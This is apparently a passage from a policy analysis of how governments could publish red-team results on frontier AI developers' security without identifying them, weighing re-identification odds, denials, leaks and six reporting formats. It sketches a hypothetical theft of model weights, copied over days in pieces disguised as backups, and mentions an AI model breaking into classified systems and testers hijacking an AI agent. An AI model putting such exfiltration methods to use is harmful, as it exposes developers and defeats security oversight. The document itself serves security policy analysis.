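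The scope of the audits could still widen. In early December, the companies and the government had not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must cover, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

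| Arrangement | Companies | What it tests | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CAISI agreements** | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Models, before and after release | Some results in the past; reportedly halted in 2026 |
| **NSA program** | Not disclosed | Models' ability to hack | Benchmark is classified |
| **Partnerships under the June memorandum** | Not disclosed | Possibly models, networks or data centers | No duty to publish |
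| **Auditors under the accord** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Controls on models' capabilities and behavior | No known duty to publish |

The government has become more secretive about AI testing in 2026. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asked them to let the center publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that, in August, the White House had no plans to release its framework for vetting models. By November, the center's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

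CISA has the most experience writing reports about unnamed organizations but had no visible part in the government's latest AI security project in October, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). If the NSA runs the red-team exercises instead, an intelligence agency will decide what the public learns about them.

### Six candidates

Anyone can draw up a list of likely candidates from public documents. Five companies have testing agreements and six signed the accord. Four are in both groups, so the list has seven names. A report about "a developer that has a testing agreement and signed the accord" could only refer to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or SpaceX. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, which would make the initial list shorter.

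Suppose a report describes one of six developers. An outsider who knows nothing else gives each a 1 in 6 chance. If the report also mentions that the developer rents its computers from a cloud company, and three of the six do, the chance for each of those three rises to 1 in 3. If two of the three then issue convincing denials to the press, only one is left. One detail and two denials are enough to identify the developer here, whereas four details still left two candidates in the earlier example with 3,000 organizations.

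Reporting only the number that failed protects the developers a little better. Suppose the government tests all six developers and reports that two failed. An outsider would give each a 1 in 3 chance of having failed. A developer that knows it failed can infer that one of its five rivals also failed, so it gives each rival a 1 in 5 chance. A developer that knows it passed can infer that two of its rivals failed, so it gives each a 2 in 5 chance.

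| Published result | Outsider's estimate for each developer | Estimate for each rival by a developer that failed | Estimate for each rival by a developer that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One of six failed** | 1 in 6 | 0 | 1 in 5 |
| **Two of six failed** | 1 in 3 | 1 in 5 | 2 in 5 |
| **Three of six failed** | 1 in 2 | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| **Five of six failed** | 5 in 6 | 4 in 5 | Certain |
| **All six failed** | Certain | Certain | No developer passed |

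These estimates assume that the developers looked equally secure before the report and that rivals do not compare results. If two developers that passed told each other, they would know that the two failures were among the other four, and would give each of those a 1 in 2 chance of having failed.

If the government reports that all six developers failed, leaving out their names protects none of them, so it might as well name them. The statement also isn't unfair to any developer, since none is blamed for another's failure.

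### Why the others would deny it

Developers that did well have a reason to say so, and their disclosures can expose one that did badly. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. If sellers can prove the quality of their products at no cost, and buyers know they can, nearly every seller ends up doing so, a result economists call unraveling.

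In a hypothetical case, a red team scores six developers 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 and tells each its own score. Until one publishes, customers assume that each has the average score, 50. The developers with 60, 80 and 100 look better if they publish, so they do. Customers then assume that each silent developer has the average of the remaining scores, 20, so the developer with 40 publishes too. That lowers the average to 10, and the developer with 20 publishes. Only the developer with 0 stays silent, and customers can infer its score.

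When a report describes one unnamed developer, denials from other developers can help identify it. If six developers are equally likely to be the subject, each convincing denial raises the chance for each of those still silent, from 1 in 6 to 1 in 5, then 1 in 4, and so on. A developer might ignore a 17% suspicion but want to answer a 50% one, so early denials can lead to more.

Denials can identify a developer even if some are false. Suppose three developers are equally likely to be the one described in the findings, and two deny it while the third stays silent. Suppose also that a developer has an 80% chance of denying it if the denial is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The chance of this pattern is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, if the findings describe the silent developer, and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.032, for each of the other two. The chance that they describe the silent developer is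 therefore 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.032 + 0.032), or about 89%.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already publicly described flaws that US and British government testers found in their products, according to CyberScoop. One flaw helped testers take over another user's AI agent in half of their attempts. The companies published this bad news about their products, at least when they could choose the wording, so a developer with good news about its network would probably want to publish it too.

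Several things could stop the unraveling:

- **Lack of proof.** A developer can say that its weights are safe, but customers may not believe it without the red team's private report. The government could forbid developers to show that report to anyone.
- **An agreement made in advance.** All the developers could promise, before any test, neither to confirm nor to deny that a report is about them. This would also prevent those that passed from telling their customers. A developer that had not taken part would not be bound by the promise and could rule itself out.
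- **Doubt about who took part.** If outsiders don't know which developers the red team tested, a silent developer may simply have no result to publish. The NSA's silence about its partners helps in this way.
- **Fear of the next test.** A developer that denies a report this year and says nothing about next year's will look guilty. A cautious one may prefer never to comment.

Unraveling also requires developers to know their own results. The NSA does not have to tell a developer how it has assessed a model (Breaking Defense, 2026), but a red team would have to share its findings so that the developer could fix the weaknesses.

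An advance agreement is probably the most effective of these obstacles. It works only if every developer keeps to it, and each of the five not in the report has a reason to break it.

### Who takes the blame

If no developer denies being the one that failed, all six share the blame. As in the utility example, a customer might start out thinking that a red team had a 60% chance of copying any given developer's weights. After reading about one unnamed failure, she would raise her estimate to 67% for each of the six.

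If the report added that the red team had tested all six developers and succeeded against only one, her estimate would instead fall to 17% for each. A government that publishes a single failure without saying how many developers it tested can therefore damage the reputation of developers that did well.

Sharing the blame also weakens the incentive to spend money on security. Suppose a failure would cost a named developer $600 million in lost business, but customers would spread the same loss over all six developers if they didn't know which one failed. Preventing the failure would cost the developer $200 million. That is worth spending if the report will name it. If the report won't, prevention saves the developer only its $100 million share, so it has a financial reason to let the failure happen, and the other five would then lose $500 million between them over something they could not have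 prevented. These figures are invented, and real customers might react less to an unnamed failure, which would weaken the incentive further.

A milder version of this happened in 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had assessed AI risks for the State Department, described a security official at an unnamed lab who was unworried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. Gladstone's founders were puzzled that labs expected spies to show off what they had stolen. The account was of a conversation, relayed secondhand, rather than a test result. It raised doubts about every leading lab without requiring any particular one to respond.

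Silence can also be unfair to an innocent developer. A company may have a general policy of not discussing security, or a contract that forbids it. Once its rivals have denied being the developer in the report, customers cannot distinguish such a company from the one that failed.

### Readers with inside knowledge

Leaks are as much of a risk for a frontier AI developer as they were for the federal agency that reporters identified a day after CISA's 2022 advisory. In 2026 several developers privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and the government asked them to pause the work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the secret "held for months" and names Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. Repairs to a large network can take much longer.

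A leak can come from a member of Congress as well as from a disgruntled insider. At a public hearing in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that an AI tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. SecurityWeek reported that the tool was Anthropic's Mythos model and that the NSA declined to comment. The government had every reason to keep this result quiet because it concerned its own systems. A developer's result could come out the same way after members of Congress heard it in a briefing.

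People also move between the government and the developers. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA, left in 2024 and joined OpenAI's board the same year, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Elizabeth Kelly, who led CAISI when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal. There is no sign that either has disclosed a test result. But someone who has worked at one developer may recognize its network in a report while working for another, and a colleague may notice the reaction. An engineer who has worked at two of the six developers and recognizes neither in the report can narrow the candidates to four.

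The most dangerous readers work for foreign intelligence services. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that China has strong reasons to steal unreleased models. It also cites a 2023 break-in to OpenAI's internal messaging system and 2024 charges against a former Google employee for stealing AI trade secrets. An intelligence service that has already been inside a developer's network could compare that network with the red-team report to work out whether the report describes it.

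Such a service may not need to work out which developer the report describes, because it can try the method on all of them. If it tried the six in random order, it would need 3.5 attempts on average to reach the right one. With 3,000 utilities, it would need about 1,500. Other developers may have the same weakness, which would shorten the search. Each attempt carries some risk of detection, but a state that wants the weights badly enough will accept it. Leaving out the name may therefore protect a developer's reputation for a while, but it does little to protect the weights. A detailed account should not be published until the developer has fixed the weakness and the others have had time to check for it, even if it leaves out the name.

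### One finding in six forms

Suppose a red team gets into a developer's network with a contractor's password. It finds an access key in a researcher's files and uses it to reach the storage system that holds the weights of an unreleased model. Over nine days, it copies the weights to an outside machine without anyone noticing, in pieces small enough to look like routine backups. (A careful team would copy a dummy file of the same size instead.) The government could publish this hypothetical finding in six ways.

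| Form | What the public would read | Anonymity | Use to defenders | Public assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single case** | A full account of the attack on "a frontier AI developer" | Weak | High | Low, and unfair to the others |
| **Count** | "The team copied weights unnoticed at two of six developers" | Weak, and none if all six failed | Low | Moderate for the industry, low for any one developer |
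| **Pooled result** | "The team copied the most valuable files unnoticed at 9 of 24 AI, cloud and chip companies over four years" | Fairly strong | Low | Low |
| **Themes** | "Some companies did not watch for slow copying of large files" | Strong if several had the weakness | Moderate | Very low |
| **Restricted detail and a short statement** | "Tests found serious weaknesses in the protection of model weights. Repairs are under way" | Fairly strong toward the public, weak toward rivals | High for those who get the detail | Low |
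| **Named result after repair** | "The team copied this developer's weights unnoticed in 2027. It tried again in 2028 and failed" | None | High if it includes the method | High, but only for a time |

Of the fully public formats that omit the developer's name, a report on a single case would teach other developers the most. They could check whether their own researchers keep access keys in files, and whether anyone would notice a backup going to the wrong place. But the details that make the case useful also help identify the developer. Its method of storing weights, its contractors and the size of its models may each match only two or three of the six developers. Removing all of these details would leave advice about passwords and monitoring that CISA has already published several times.

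A count of failures would be more informative about frontier developers than CISA's yearly figures are about infrastructure, because a government could test the same group every year. If it tested the same six developers each time, a fall from four failures to one would mean that at least three had improved enough to stop the red team. Legislators could use that to decide whether the industry needs stricter rules. Defenders would learn little, because the count doesn't show how the team got in.

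Pooling protects an AI developer better when the added companies guard something similarly valuable, such as chip designs or customers' data. Suppose the 24 companies in the pool are six AI developers, eight cloud companies and ten chip companies. If nine failed, an outsider who saw no difference between the groups would give each company a 38% chance of having failed. But the nine could include anywhere from none to all six of the AI developers, so the result is hardly evidence about AI developers.

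The group would also be smaller than the sum of its three categories, because some companies belong to more than one. Google builds models, runs a cloud service and designs chips, and Nvidia makes chips and signed the accord for AI developers. The government would have to count each company once. It would also have to avoid publishing running totals. If one report gave 9 failures out of 24 and the next gave 10 out of 25, anyone who knew which company had joined would know that it had failed.

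A pooled report would also have to say "the most valuable files" instead of "model weights", which would reveal that the finding came from a company that builds or stores AI models. The vaguer wording makes the report less useful to an AI developer, because the best defense may depend on the kind of file. Weights are unusually large, for example, so a strict limit on how much data can leave the storage system might prevent their theft but not the theft of a chip design. Waiting four years for enough results would also make the advice old by the time it appeared.

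A government can avoid the delay by publishing themes, and it can mention model weights if several developers had the weakness. But customers could not tell how many companies had it, as with the themes from Britain's financial tests. If the red team has tested only one developer, "some companies" is either false or barely hides that the finding concerns a single company.

Sharing details with only a restricted group works better in frontier AI than in most industries. If CISA sent an advisory only to some water utilities, thousands of others would miss the lesson. In frontier AI, nearly everyone who needs the details works at the six developers or at the companies that run their data centers. The government could give the full account to a few security staff at each. The Cipher Brief recommends setting up an information-sharing body for AI companies, similar to those in other sectors, which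 could pass the account on. The recipients would try to guess which rival it described, and a developer that had passed would have only five candidates. Developers that had also failed might be less willing to share their guesses.

Sending the account to six companies gives spies six places to steal it from. A break-in like the one at OpenAI in 2023 could expose a rival's weaknesses as well as the victim's. It would be safer to brief people in person first and circulate the technical details after the repair.

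The public would have to take the short statement on trust unless someone independent had read the full account. A congressional committee could read it, as it can the nonpublic results of mock attacks on nuclear sites. The committee may find it harder to get answers from the developers themselves. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that since November 2026 federal contractors have had to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. These requirements would apply to any developer with federal contracts, and could keep a committee from learning what the red team had told the company.

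A named result published after repair is the only one of the six forms that lets customers compare developers. The usual objection to naming is that organizations would stop volunteering, which could happen here because the June memorandum covers only "willing" companies. But with six developers, everyone would notice if one dropped out, and the government could ask it why. Repeat tests are also more practical for six developers than for American water utilities, which would be impossible to retest in full. Retesting the developers each year would take far fewer teams than CISA needed for the 143 assessments it reported for fiscal year 2023.

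A failed second attempt would show that the developer had closed one route and noticed, or at least stopped, one team, but not that the weights were safe. The Cipher Brief notes that some experts think commercial security products and practices cannot currently defend internet-connected systems against nation states. Customers would still know more than they do now, when developers mostly vouch for their own security.

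The government would have to publish all six results on the same day. If it released each result when the developer finished its repairs, customers would assume that any developer still missing from the list had failed. The same would happen if it named only those that had passed. A joint date also gives the slowest developer a deadline, but that developer may still have an open weakness when the date arrives. In that case, the government could publish the result and withhold the method.
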